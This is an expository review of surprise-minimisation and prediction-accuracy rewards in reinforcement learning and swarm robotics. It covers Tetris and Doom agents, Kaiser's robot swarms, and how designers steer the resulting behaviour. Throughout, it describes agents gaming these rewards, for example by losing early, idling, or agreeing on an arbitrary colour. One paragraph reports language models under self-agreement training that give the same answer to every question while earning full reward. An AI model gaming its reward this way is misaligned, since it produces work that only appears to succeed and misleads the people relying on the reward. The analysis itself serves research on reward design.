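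Rough arithmetic shows why order and good play coincide in Tetris. Suppose a careless player repeatedly lets the board fill up until the game empties it, so that each of the 40 cells is full about half the time. Each cell then contributes −0.69 to the reward per step, for a total of −27.7. A player who clears rows might keep all but the bottom eight cells empty. If those eight are full half the time, the total rises to −5.5 per step.

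This calculation depends on the game continuing after a loss, and at first it did not. In an appendix, Berseth and colleagues report that SMiRL agents tended to end their episodes early. In Tetris, they quickly stacked pieces into a single tower and lost. In Doom, they ended the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state.

In Tetris, losing early made sense under this reward. Each move earned a log-probability, which is never above zero, so an extra move could never raise the total. A player who loses after five moves at −8 each ends up with −40, while one who survives 500 moves at −5 each ends up with −2,500.

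Berseth and colleagues therefore changed the rules to remove the benefit of losing early. In Tetris, a loss now emptied the board, but the episode continued and the density model kept its record. A loss therefore replaced a full board with an empty one in the middle of the agent's record. In Doom, they turned on "god mode", in which the player cannot die.

In Tetris, the reset rule determines whether minimising surprise favours winning or losing. If the game froze a lost board until the end of the episode instead of resetting it, playing well would take the same skill, but after a loss the reward would climb towards its maximum of zero because the board would no longer change. A SMiRL agent would then do best by losing in the first few moves.

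The result in Doom also depends on the environment. With god mode on, a fireball cannot end the episode, so the agent has a reason to dodge only if being hit makes the screen look more unusual. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's behaviour depends strongly on what its state includes, and suggest that designers could use this to specify tasks.

The humanoid's skills depended less on the rules about when an episode ends. When Berseth and colleagues fixed the length of the episodes, the agents still learned to fall less often at the cliff and on the pedestal, but training ran into difficulty on the moving platform.

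The agents still had to work out how to clear rows or recover their balance, since the reward did not specify how. But these skills were useful because the designers had chosen environments in which succeeding also kept things orderly. In HauntedHouse, the agent can escape the disruption permanently by reaching a safe room. This room is a kind of dark room, but it is also where the designers want the agent to go.

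### What happens in a quiet environment?

Berseth and colleagues also proposed a way to measure an environment's instability. They trained a SMiRL agent and a novelty-seeking agent (RND) in each environment, estimated the entropy, or variety, of the states each reached, and compared it with that of a random agent. The gap in the last column is the sum of the two differences, and a more negative gap means a less stable environment.

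| Environment | Novelty-seeking minus random | SMiRL minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

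The last six rows are Atari games. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games because they lack a clear negative gap. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent reached more varied states than the random agent, so it failed even at minimising surprise.

The gap is of limited use in choosing a method, because calculating it requires training a SMiRL agent first. It also measures whether an agent can create order, not whether that order is useful. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on the game score in simplified versions of Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix ended up with about the same entropy as random agents. If agents were rewarded for order in these games, good play and random play would therefore earn about the same reward.

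Experiments by Hugessen's group, which includes Berseth, support both sides of the original argument. The surprise-minimising agent again solved Tetris, and it learned the game better from its own reward than an agent did from the game's reward. The group also built a field of randomly moving butterflies. On a 32-by-32 grid, the surprise-minimising agent learned to catch them because each catch removed a source of random movement. On a 10-by-10 grid, even a random agent caught most of them.

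An agent trained to minimise surprise learned to stand still in a static maze with one exit. It also scored zero in the Atari game Freeway, where an agent rewarded for surprise did fairly well. The maze result fits an earlier warning in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) that surprise minimisation relies on strong assumptions about how random the environment is, and teaches nothing interesting where there is little randomness. Berseth, who helped develop SMiRL, co-wrote that paper and so acknowledges the limitation.

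A more recent test gives weaker support for the butterfly result. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) tested SMiRL with 15 random seeds on 10-by-10 versions of both environments. SMiRL caught an average of 2.71 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker, 3.26 for the novelty-seeking RND, and 4.11 for an agent trained on the number of catches. In the maze, SMiRL reached the exit in only about 1% of episodes during its best stretch of training, while RND reached it in every episode during its own best stretch.

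The butterfly comparison is not a strong test of SMiRL. Furutanpey and Dustdar used only the small grid, where an agent moving at random already catches many butterflies, and their averages include the early part of training. They also trained for 250,000 steps, compared with 10 million in Hugessen's experiments. Still, an environment full of random movement should suit SMiRL, and a method that seeks novelty did better there. The maze result is clearer, although SMiRL did no worse than the random walker, which never found the exit either.

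One way to prevent sustained passivity is to limit the environment's resources, so that behaviours that would otherwise be stable cannot continue. Belikov (2026) proposes such an experiment in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* but has no results yet. Limited energy alone may not be enough for an agent that minimises surprise, because a steadily draining battery is fairly predictable. Running out of energy would also have to make the agent's later states more surprising, as losing at Tetris did under the reset rule.

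### Surprise as a small part of the reward

If the agent also receives a task reward, the environment does not have to supply the task. Berseth and colleagues added the SMiRL reward to ordinary task rewards, weighted so that the two were similar in size. Agents learned faster in Tetris and in one Doom scenario. The benefit was larger in the harder Doom scenario and for a humanoid learning to walk, with fewer deaths and falls. The humanoid learned faster still when the density model started with eight recordings of walking, which made walking familiar from the start.

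They expected the SMiRL term to help when the task involves avoiding unpredictable events such as falling or dying, because it then gives the agent frequent feedback that roughly agrees with the task.

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, tried the combination on a very different problem. Their simulated controller sets electricity prices for office workers, who move some of their consumption to cheaper hours. The controller's main reward is for lowering what the building pays for its energy. Arnold and colleagues added a SMiRL term that favours days on which consumption resembles that of earlier days:

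total reward = energy reward + α × SMiRL reward

With the SMiRL term and α at about 0.12, the controller reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the term. Both versions ended up with the same energy reward, but consumption was steadier from day to day with the term.

The SMiRL term helped only when its weight was about right. At 0.01 it made no noticeable difference, and at 0.25 or more the controller did worse than without it and settled on a poorer solution. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much surprise minimisation may discourage exploration. The two reward terms have different scales, so a weight of 0.12 does not mean that surprise makes up 12% of the reward, and the same weight could be far too large or too small in another system.

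The evidence for faster learning is encouraging but limited. Arnold and colleagues chose the weight by trying several values, which favours the version with SMiRL. The bands around their learning curves show variation within 100-step stretches of training, so they do not show how much the result would change if the experiment were repeated.

The controller also learned to shift consumption to just before prices rose. This saved the building money, but if many buildings did the same, the resulting large peak would be bad for the grid. Arnold and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a cost missing from their simulation. The SMiRL term could not make up for the omission, because a peak at the same time every day is familiar.

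Penalising surprise was less successful at teaching caution. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with simulated agents in an arena where a robot predator chased them as they tried to reach a goal. The mice often waited near the entrance, while ordinary agents headed straight for the goal. Han and colleagues added a penalty for surprise to the agent's task reward, hoping it would learn to wait, but its routes hardly changed and it still did not wait at the entrance.

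They suggest that the penalty treated every change alike, so it may have discouraged moves from danger to safety as well as moves into danger. They got better results by penalising variation in expected task reward between possible actions and exaggerating bad encounters with the predator during training. With both changes, the agent waited in 32.4% of trials, compared with 27.7% for the mice and none for the ordinary agent. Unlike surprise, the new penalty depends on the task reward, so it can be larger where a wrong move would lose more reward.

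The result is only indirect evidence about SMiRL. Han and colleagues replaced the density model with the error in predicting the next state, so they penalised unpredictable states instead of unfamiliar ones. Their text describes a penalty, but their formulas add surprisal to the reward, which would encourage surprise. If the code followed the formulas, the experiment did not test surprise minimisation.

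An agent can also be trained to make its own actions predictable. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) describes a method that minimises the entropy of an agent's action sequences, given the states it encounters. The method aims to guide learning towards simple, consistent policies for systems such as legged robots. Predictability can therefore affect how the robot moves without having to define the robot's goal.

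### A robot that learns to follow walls

SMiRL uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution, but it also replaces next-step prediction with familiarity. Kaiser tried a simpler alternative that kept next-step prediction, using one simulated Thymio II robot in a walled arena, one metre on each side, with an L-shaped obstacle. A small neural network predicted the readings of the robot's five front sensors. It learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts connection strengths to reduce errors.

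The actor has no correct answers to learn from, so Kaiser gave it a fixed template. If one chosen sensor exceeds a threshold, the robot turns in a set direction. Otherwise, if a second sensor exceeds its own threshold, the robot turns in a second set direction, which may be the same as the first. If neither sensor exceeds its threshold, the robot drives straight ahead. The template has six adjustable values: two sensors, two thresholds and two directions.

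Every 750 steps, Kaiser tested the predictor on the newest data and then trained it further. The actor counted as unsuitable if the predictor scored extremely badly, if its scores stayed negative or stopped improving, or if the robot's safety layer intervened to prevent a collision. The procedure then changed one of the six values at random and restarted the predictor from scratch.

All eight runs reached the target score, after an average of about 16 minutes of simulated time. In every run the robot followed the walls, clockwise in four and anticlockwise in four. The results were much more consistent than the swarms', and wall following is more active than parking or circling.

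The way Kaiser measured prediction probably explains much of this. The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average reading)

A predictor that always forecasts the average reading has an R² of 0, and a perfect one has an R² of 1. If the readings hardly vary, the denominator is tiny, and even small errors produce a very low score. The swarm experiments' fitness formula makes it easy to score highly with steady readings, but R² rewards the predictor only for explaining changes in the readings. Kaiser notes that scores below −25 usually came from a robot stuck in a corner.

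The rest of the set-up also favoured movement. The template makes the robot drive unless its sensors trigger a turn, and after the predictor's first round of training, the procedure changed any actor that relied on the safety layer. A robot that has to keep moving, avoid collisions and produce varied but predictable readings has few options besides following a wall. Kaiser's rules therefore come close to specifying wall-following, although they never mention walls.

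The approach has not yet worked on a wider range of tasks. Kaiser's preliminary tests in a maze and on a line-following task were not promising, probably because the template allows so few behaviours. A more flexible actor would have more values to adjust, which could make the search much slower or even impractical. A swarm would be harder still, since the robots would also have to predict each other.

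## Why can a swarm predict well and still fail the task?

The swarms that formed patterns in the grid world could not really fail, because they had no target pattern. In two other studies, one swarm had to agree on the more common colour of a floor, and another had to push scattered blocks together. Prediction accuracy was high in both, at 0.81 in the colour task and at least 0.86 in the block task. Yet the first swarm chose the right colour only half the time, and the second left every block in place in about half of its runs.

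### Twenty robots on a two-coloured floor

Kaiser and colleagues put 20 simulated robots in a walled arena, two metres on each side, with a floor of black and white tiles. The swarm had to agree on which colour was more common, a task called collective perception. On the main test floor, 66% of the tiles were one colour and 34% were the other.

The actor controlled less than in the earlier experiments. It chose only each robot's opinion, black or white, while fixed rules drove the robots around at random. In each cycle, a robot sampled the floor for 10 seconds on average and calculated how much of the sample matched its current opinion. It then broadcast that opinion to robots within 70 cm, for longer if the match was better. On a floor that is 66% white, a robot that favours white, the correct opinion, broadcasts for 6.6 seconds on average, and one that favours black for 3.4. The robot then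 listened for three seconds and stored the opinions of up to four neighbours, after which the actor chose its opinion again. The actor made about ten such choices per robot in a 200-second trial.

The predictor forecast three readings for the robot's next choice:

- the share of neighbours' opinions that were white
- the number of opinions received, as a fraction of the maximum of four
- the colour of the floor under the robot

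Kaiser and colleagues tested each pair of networks in six trials, on three floors and on copies of those floors with the colours swapped to avoid a bias towards one colour. The pair's fitness was the lowest of its six scores.

With prediction accuracy as the only reward, the median fitness of ten runs was 0.81. Every trial ended in consensus, after 41 seconds on average, but the swarm agreed on the wrong colour in half of them. Some of the evolved controllers always chose black and the others always chose white, whatever the floor looked like.

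### What a fixed opinion earns

The number of opinions received was almost always at its maximum, whatever opinions the robots held, so every controller easily earned the third of the score that depended on predicting it. If the controller always chooses the same opinion, the neighbours' opinions are just as easy to predict. Once each robot has completed a cycle, the share of white opinions stays at 1 if the controller always chooses white, and at 0 if it always chooses black.

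The remaining prediction is the floor colour. The robots wander for many seconds between choices, so the next tile is close to a random draw. A predictor that repeats the current colour is right whenever two draws match, which happens in 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%, of cases. Averaging this 0.55 with the other two scores, both 1, gives 0.85. The measured score of 0.81 was the worst of six trials and included the opening seconds, when opinions were still mixed. It is therefore about the score to expect from a fixed opinion and a crude forecast of the floor.

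On average, the evolved forecasts for the floor closely matched the true share of white tiles. A predictor that repeats the current colour would produce the same match, so the result does not show that the swarm had estimated this share and failed to use it.

This score does not depend on whether the consensus is right. If all the robots favour white, the neighbours' opinions are 1 whether the floor is mostly white or mostly black. The swapped floors could not discourage a fixed opinion because that opinion scored equally well on both versions.

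In principle, a swarm that decided correctly could score slightly higher. The predictor also receives the robot's own opinion as input. If opinions matched the more common floor colour, the predictor could use this input to forecast that colour every time. It would then be right in 66% of cases instead of 55%, which would add about 0.04 to the score. But the swarm would first have to weigh the evidence, and its opinions would stay mixed and hard to forecast while it did so.

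### Adding the right answer to the fitness

Kaiser and colleagues then made the score depend on the task:

penalised fitness = F × ((1 − L)/P + L)

F is prediction accuracy, L is the share of robots with the right opinion at the end of the trial, and P, which is 2 here, sets the size of the penalty. A swarm scores its full prediction accuracy if every robot is right, three quarters of it if half are right, and half of it if none are.

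A fixed opinion is wrong on three of the six floors. Only the lowest score counts, so a pair with an accuracy of 0.81 and a fixed opinion would score about 0.41. A pair that brought three quarters of its robots to the correct opinion on every floor would keep 88% of its accuracy. The search can therefore progress before any swarm solves the whole task.

On an easier floor, split 80% to 20%, all ten runs now produced swarms that agreed on the right colour in every trial. On the 66% floor, seven of the ten did. Of the other three, two never reached a consensus and one reached it in only two of its six trials. All three leaned towards the right colour, and none settled on the wrong one.

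The median penalised fitness on the 66% floor was 0.77. Most of the swarms were fully correct, and a fully correct swarm receives no penalty, so 0.77 is probably the prediction accuracy of a swarm that does the task. The swarms with fixed opinions had scored 0.81 on the same floor after half as many generations. Rewarding prediction alone would therefore probably have selected slightly against a working decision rule.

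Kaiser and colleagues also evolved controllers that were rewarded only for correct opinions. They compared all the successful methods with two standard rules: the voter model, in which a robot copies a random neighbour, and the majority rule, in which it adopts the most common opinion around it. The table gives the share of 1,000 trials that ended in the right consensus and the average time to consensus. Both figures are medians over ten runs for evolved controllers.

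| Decision rule | 80% floor | 66% floor | 60% floor | 55% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 100%, 95 s | 97%, 155 s | 83%, 193 s | 60%, 206 s |
| Majority rule | 97%, 70 s | 84%, 85 s | 73%, 87 s | 61%, 94 s |
| Task reward, evolved on 80% floor | 100%, 56 s | 100%, 85 s | 98%, 112 s | 86%, 140 s |
| Task reward, evolved on 66% floor | 100%, 58 s | 100%, 91 s | 96%, 123 s | 81%, 151 s |
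| Penalised fitness, evolved on 80% floor | 100%, 61 s | 99%, 108 s | 93%, 141 s | 62%, 152 s |
| Penalised fitness, evolved on 66% floor | 100%, 57 s | 100%, 93 s | 96%, 128 s | 71%, 166 s |

The evolved controllers beat the voter model on speed and the majority rule on accuracy. This may be partly because the evolved actors also receive the colour under the robot as input when they choose, while the two standard rules do not.

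Adding prediction accuracy to the task reward helped little. Kaiser and colleagues had expected it to speed up decisions, because a consensus is easy to forecast, but they report that it did not. They still suggest that it can help in difficult settings, because the penalised fitness gave better results when swarms evolved on the harder floor than on the easier one. That comparison changes the floor rather than the reward, and on the same floor the task reward alone did about as well or better. An earlier benchmark by Kaiser was more favourable, with 88% on the 55% floor, but it tested only one representative pair of networks.

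The benchmark also shows how easily a bad test could hide this failure. Black was the more common colour in every trial, so a controller that always chose black would have been right every time, in about 41 seconds, and would have beaten every controller in the table. Kaiser and colleagues left such fixed-opinion controllers out of the comparison and checked that the others performed similarly on mostly white floors.

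### Agreement and accuracy elsewhere

Language models can learn the same shortcut when they are rewarded for agreeing with themselves. In one training method, a model answers each question several times and earns a reward for every attempt that matches its most common answer, so nobody has to supply the correct answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a run in which this reward jumped while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics problem, and it earned the full reward both times.

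A language model has an advantage over the robots because it can already answer many questions when this training begins. At first, its most common answer is often the right one, so rewarding agreement can also reward accuracy. The robots start with random networks, and their agreement carries no information about the floor. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that models can improve from their own outputs, but calls it an open question when training without correct answers works.

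A measure that leaves out the task can still correlate with success at it. In *Empowerment-based prediction of swarm performance in collective perception*, Trendafilov, Almansoori and colleagues (2024) calculated empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions can send through its environment to its own later sensor readings. They compared it with the performance of 20 simulated robots on nine floor patterns at five communication ranges. The correlation between empowerment and accuracy was about 0.95.

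That result shows where a controller that could already do the task does well. The calculation uses only the properties of the robots and their environment, so on any one floor it would give the same value for a controller that always chose black. It therefore could not have prevented the fixed opinions.

### Robots that could tidy up

In collective perception, the actor had no influence on the colour under the robot, but in the construction task, robots change what their block sensors read by pushing blocks. *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2019) scattered 32 to 75 blocks on a grid without walls. A robot could push one block into an empty cell, but not two blocks at once. Six of its sensors detected robots in the six cells ahead, and another six detected blocks in the same cells.

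Kaiser and Hamann expected the reward to favour "boring" environments, with many blocks in some areas and few in others, because robots there can easily forecast whether they will see a block. They ran evolution 20 times in each of seven set-ups. A program then labelled the blocks in each run as scattered, pairs, lines or clusters, whichever they most resembled. The table also gives the average score of robots that spin on the spot and forecast "empty" for every sensor.

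| Grid | Robots | Blocks | Evolved accuracy | Spinning robots | Runs with moved blocks | Scattered, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 10 | 32 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 11 | 80% to 68% |
| 16 by 16 | 16 | 32 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 11 | 85% to 70% |
| 16 by 16 | 32 | 32 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 14 | 93% to 38% |
| 20 by 20 | 20 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 10 | 98% to 93% |
| 20 by 20 | 25 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 10 | 93% to 88% |
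| 20 by 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7 | 88% to 68% |
| 20 by 20 | 25 | 75 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 6 | 45% to 38% |

The evolved swarms' accuracy looks impressive only because most cells are empty. It was within 0.02 of the spinning robots' score in every set-up. Evolution probably achieved slightly more than this gap suggests, because the table again compares the swarms' worst trials with an average.

Robots could also move blocks without building anything. With fewer robots than blocks, at the lower block density, the robots moved blocks in 10 or 11 runs per set-up, but only a few of those runs ended with a different kind of arrangement. All the pushing happened early, and no block moved in the last 128 steps on the smaller grid or the last 200 on the larger one. In the runs where no block moved at all, the robots mostly turned on the spot.

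The set-up with 32 robots and 32 blocks came closest to what Kaiser and Hamann had expected. It had the most runs with moved blocks and the largest drop in scattering, and it was the only one to beat the spinning robots' average. But blocks moved in half as many runs with 50 robots and 50 blocks, even though the densities were the same and only the grid was larger. With 20 runs of each set-up, chance could explain much of this difference.

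### Telling the robots what to expect

Kaiser and Hamann then fixed the predictor's outputs in advance, so that only the actor could raise the score. They used three versions, all of which predicted no robots ahead. The first predicted two blocks in a row straight ahead and nothing beside them, to encourage pairs and lines. The second predicted blocks in all six cells, to encourage clusters. The third predicted no blocks.

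These are the results for 50 robots and 50 blocks, with the score that spinning robots would get from the same forecasts:

| Forecast for blocks | Spinning robots | Evolved accuracy | Pairs or lines | Clusters | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to evolve | 0.88 | 0.87 | 33% | 0% | 68% |
| None | 0.88 | 0.91 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Two straight ahead | 0.75 | 0.82 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| All six cells | 0.50 | 0.64 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

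Robots moved blocks in every run with a forecast of blocks, and in almost every run with a forecast of no blocks. The version with the lowest accuracy produced by far the most clusters, so a builder who compared designs by raw accuracy would choose the wrong one. The improvement in accuracy over spinning robots is more informative, at 0.14 for the cluster forecast and 0.03 for the empty one. The cluster forecast works partly by penalising idleness, since a robot that spins among scattered blocks is wrong about half its sensors.

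Ten robots with 32 blocks never produced a field of clusters. In 83% of cases they made pairs. Some blocks were still moving at the end, so longer trials might have helped. Kaiser and Hamann also tried placing a few blocks together at the start as a seed. In preliminary tests, this made the robots more likely to build there, but it was less effective than fixing the forecasts.

The version that forecast no blocks is the best evidence of why the original runs failed. A free predictor could have learned to output "empty" for every sensor too, and it would have received the same reward. Yet in all six set-ups that Kaiser and Hamann tested both ways, fixing this forecast raised accuracy by about 0.02 to 0.04, and many more runs moved blocks. So better-scoring behaviour was possible in the original experiment, but evolution often did not find it.

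### How to find the cause

When a swarm predicts accurately but behaves uselessly, comparing it with a working controller can help the designer decide what to change. The designer can obtain a controller that does the task by other means, such as a task reward, and then evolve a new predictor for it while keeping the controller fixed. The designer can then compare this pair's prediction accuracy and sensor readings with those of the useless swarm.

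Sometimes the sensor readings are the same whether the swarm succeeds or fails. A construction robot sees only two cells deep, so from the end of a row it gets the same readings from two blocks as from ten. A designer who wants long lines therefore can't specify them by making the robots predict that they will see two blocks in front of them. In runs with that prediction, pairs were the main result in 55% to 85% of cases and lines in at most 15%. To check for this, the designer can test whether a simple classifier can tell the sensor logs of successful trials from those of failed ones. If it does no better than chance, longer trials and better search won't help, and the robots need a sensor that registers the difference.

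In collective perception, the logs contain enough information to check whether the neighbours' opinions match the more common floor colour. But agreement on the wrong colour is as predictable as agreement on the right one. This shows up when a controller predicts equally accurately on floors where it is right and floors where it is wrong. Adding another floor sensor would not fix this by itself. Kaiser has raised the option of giving the floor reading more weight in the score, but that would not necessarily fix it either. It would make knowing the common colour more useful to the predictor, but the predictor has a memory and could learn the colour from past readings while the robots continued to agree on the wrong one.

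A useful action can also make prediction worse before it makes it better. A robot that clears a path has to drive past changing surroundings, and a swarm that weighs evidence has to go through a period of mixed opinions. Suppose clearing lowers a robot's accuracy to 0.10 below an idle robot's for 100 steps, then keeps it 0.02 above the idle robot's on every later step. The robot breaks even after 600 steps, so evolution would select against clearing in a 500-step trial and for it in a 1,000-step trial. A plot of accuracy over time would show the early dip and later recovery, and longer trials should make the useful behaviour more common. If accuracy never rises above the idle swarm's, longer trials can reduce the average loss but can't turn it into a gain.

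This probably contributed to the failure in collective perception. Swarms that decided correctly on the 66% floor took more than 80 seconds to reach consensus, about twice as long as those with fixed opinions, and they seem to have predicted less accurately overall. Only a plot over time could show how much of the difference in accuracy came from the period of mixed opinions.

The remaining possibility is that the useful behaviour scores higher, but evolution finds an idle one first and gets stuck on it. The designer can test this by putting the working pair of networks into the starting population. If its descendants take over, the reward was adequate and the search had failed to find the behaviour, so more generations or a larger population may help. If they die out, another behaviour scores higher under the reward. The construction runs with the empty forecast suggest a search problem,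 since they scored higher under the same formula. Fixing the forecasts also left evolution with only the actor to search, which would have made good solutions easier to find.

### How this differs from a badly written task reward

The robot that earned full reward for avoiding obstacles by staying parked also got a high score in the easiest way. But its reward was meant to describe the task, so an engineer could see that it left out movement and add a term for it.

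The formula scores prediction accuracy and is not meant to measure which colour a swarm chooses, so a swarm that agrees on the wrong colour does not reveal a gap in it. The parked robot at least avoids collisions, which is part of what its designer wanted. The fixed opinions did not reflect even part of the task, and which controllers settled on black and which on white was arbitrary.

Both repairs therefore had to bring in information about the task from outside. Calculating L requires knowing the right colour and every robot's opinion, so evolution can take place only where the answer is already known, and a robot can no longer calculate its score from its own sensors. With fixed forecasts it still can, by comparing them with what it senses. But fixed forecasts are a description of the task, and robots can exploit them like any other description. For example, a pair of blocks makes a forecast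 of six blocks partly true, and the swarms of ten robots mostly got no further than pairs.

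## How can designers steer the outcome, and what does steering cost?

In the colour and construction tasks, prediction did not produce the behaviour designers wanted until they added information about the task. Designers can add this information in several places and in very different amounts. The smallest intervention is to run evolution many times, unchanged, and keep any useful behaviour that appears.

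### Picking from the results

This approach requires little of designers in advance, since they only have to recognise a useful behaviour when they see it. The reward stays task-independent because designers introduce the task after evolution has finished.

Steering takes repeated runs and inspection. On the 20-by-20 grid, 6% of runs ended in clusters, so a user who wants clusters would need about 17 runs on average to get them. Kaiser and Hamann report that a run took about 55 minutes on a 2017 laptop, so the search would take roughly 15 hours.

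Kaiser later found settings that needed less computation. They evolved 10 genomes for 500 generations instead of 50 genomes for 100, and gave each genome two trials of 200 steps instead of ten trials of 500, which cut the simulated steps by a factor of 12.5. Median fitness still rose, from 0.71 to 0.78 on the 15-by-15 grid and from 0.80 to 0.84 on the 20-by-20 grid. Some of this rise is probably an artefact, because a genome's fitness is its lowest score, and the lowest of two scores is usually higher than the lowest of ten. The comparison covered only fitness, so the new settings might produce a different mix of patterns.

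The work of inspection is harder to reduce. The program that labels finished swarms covers only patterns its designers had already seen, so it would mislabel a useful new behaviour as a familiar one. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) applies representation learning, in which a network learns for itself which features distinguish its examples, to finding new behaviours.

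The result of a single run can also mislead. Kaiser and Hamann took 50 pairs of networks that had all formed lines on the 15-by-15 grid and ran each pair again from 20 new sets of starting positions. In the original runs, 56% of the swarms had lined up mostly in one direction, either horizontally or vertically. In the retest, only 16% of the pairs favoured one of these directions in more than half of their runs. A user who picked a pair because it had formed horizontal lines would often find that it did not do so reliably from other starting positions.

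### Choosing the world and the body

Designers can also make different behaviours easy to predict without changing the reward formula. Swarm density has a strong effect, but a user with a fixed number of robots and a fixed floor area can't choose it freely. The robots' sensors are often easier to change.

The table gives more results from Kaiser and Hamann's comparison of three sensor layouts. It shows the percentage of runs that ended in each pattern, with aggregation, clustering and loose grouping combined as "groups". Each row covers 20 runs.

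| Grid | Sensors | Lines | Pairs | Groups | Random dispersion | Squares or triangular lattices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 8 around | 0 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| 20 by 20 | 6 in front | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 by 20 | 14 around | 22.5 | 27.5 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 15 by 15 | 6 in front | 30 | 5 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 by 15 | 14 around | 15 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 5 |

Geometry probably explains why robots with eight sensors spread out on the larger grid. Exactly 100 robots fit if they occupy every second cell of every second row, which leaves the eight cells around each robot empty. Each robot can then turn on the spot, predict "empty" for every sensor and always be right. With 14 sensors, the same prediction is wrong for two of the sensors.

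A robot with only forward sensors needs a steady view in one direction, which it can get by driving against the robot in front, whatever happens beside or behind it. A user who wanted lines on the larger grid could therefore have nearly tripled how often they formed by removing eight of the 14 sensors. On the smaller grid, the difference between 30% and 15% is only three runs and could easily be due to chance.

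The reward formula is still task-independent, but the designer has to know, or find out by trial and error, which arrangements are predictable for a given body and environment. Kaiser and Hamann acknowledge that this search for a suitable environment partly offsets the advantage of a generic reward. They leave open whether real applications are complex enough to produce varied behaviour without that search.

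### Rewarding more than prediction

A designer can instead add a second term to the reward. *Evolving Diverse Collective Behaviors Independent of Swarm Density* (2015) describes diverse-prediction, an extension of Hamann's method that rewards an agent for each sensory state it visits as well as for correct predictions. An agent with four binary sensors has 16 possible combinations of readings. If it stays still in a steady crowd, it visits only one of them, and the extra term rewards it for reaching other combinations.

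*Evolving Collective Behaviors With Diverse But Predictable Sensor States* (2015) argues that the drive for accurate prediction needs a complementary drive for curiosity and exploration. Rewarding varied sensor states as well as prediction reportedly works better than rewarding prediction alone. The combined reward is still independent of any task, but this also means it can't distinguish useful variety from useless variety. Fourteen binary sensors have 16,384 possible combinations of values, and a user may care about very few of them.

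Kaiser and colleagues later combined extra rewards with a more demanding world to evolve behaviour that changes when the sensor readings change. They put five simulated robots in a walled arena with a mostly empty safe zone and a risk zone containing 34 blocks and a lamp that recharged batteries. A full battery lasted 2,000 steps of a 3,000-step trial, and a robot whose battery ran out stopped moving and scored nothing more. A robot that predicted perfectly but never recharged could therefore score at most 0.67.

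The predictor forecast the readings of five distance sensors and a light sensor. The designers left out the compass and battery level because both are trivial to predict and so give no incentive for more interesting behaviour.

They tried two additions to the reward. The homing version scored each step as

b × A + (1 − b) × L

where b is the battery level from 0 to 1, A is the prediction accuracy for the distance sensors, and L is the light reading, which is highest at the lamp. As the battery runs down, being near the lamp counts for more and predicting well counts for less.

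The curiosity version limited the reward for a robot whose readings stayed constant. After 150 steps without a change, the maximum reward per step began to fall, and it reached zero after 350. Any change in a reading restored the full maximum.

Some runs with the curiosity reward also used modified robots or a modified world. In one variant, robots that touched each other shared their charge equally. In another, a robot in the risk zone could suddenly lose all its charge. In a third, the blocks and the lamp changed position four times during each trial. Including combinations, there were five settings with the curiosity reward and one with the homing reward, each run ten times.

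All ten homing runs produced robots that drove to the risk zone early and stayed there for a median of 2,754 of the 3,000 steps. The formula favours staying because a robot at the lamp has a high light reading and a nearly full battery, so it scores about as high as its prediction accuracy allows. Leaving would raise its score only if its sensors were much easier to predict elsewhere, and any gain would shrink as the battery drained.

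Most of the 50 curiosity runs also ended with robots staying near the lamp. In several others, the robots followed walls or wandered in and out of the risk zone, and recharged when they happened to pass the lamp. In five runs the robots failed to recharge, mostly because they drove in circles in the safe zone until their batteries were empty. Four of these failures occurred in the setting where robots could suddenly lose their charge but could not share it.

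The curiosity rule did little to discourage circling. Circling keeps the light reading changing slightly, and under the rule as written, even a tiny change avoids the penalty.

A few runs came closer to the goal. Their robots circled or wandered in one zone and moved to the other depending on their battery level. The predictors adjusted their light forecasts to the robots' distance from the lamp only in the circling swarms. All of these runs included at least one change to the robots or the world, but one performed poorly because several robots never recharged.

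The setting with moving blocks and shared charge had the highest median fitness of the five curiosity settings, at 0.82, so moving the obstacles did not make prediction harder overall. Predicting low distance readings works fairly well wherever the blocks are, so a robot does not always have to respond when its world changes a great deal.

Kaiser and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They did not test the ordinary prediction reward in this arena because they did not expect it to produce more dynamic behaviour. Without that comparison, the results can't show how much the curiosity term contributed, because the battery alone gave the robots a strong reason to find the lamp.

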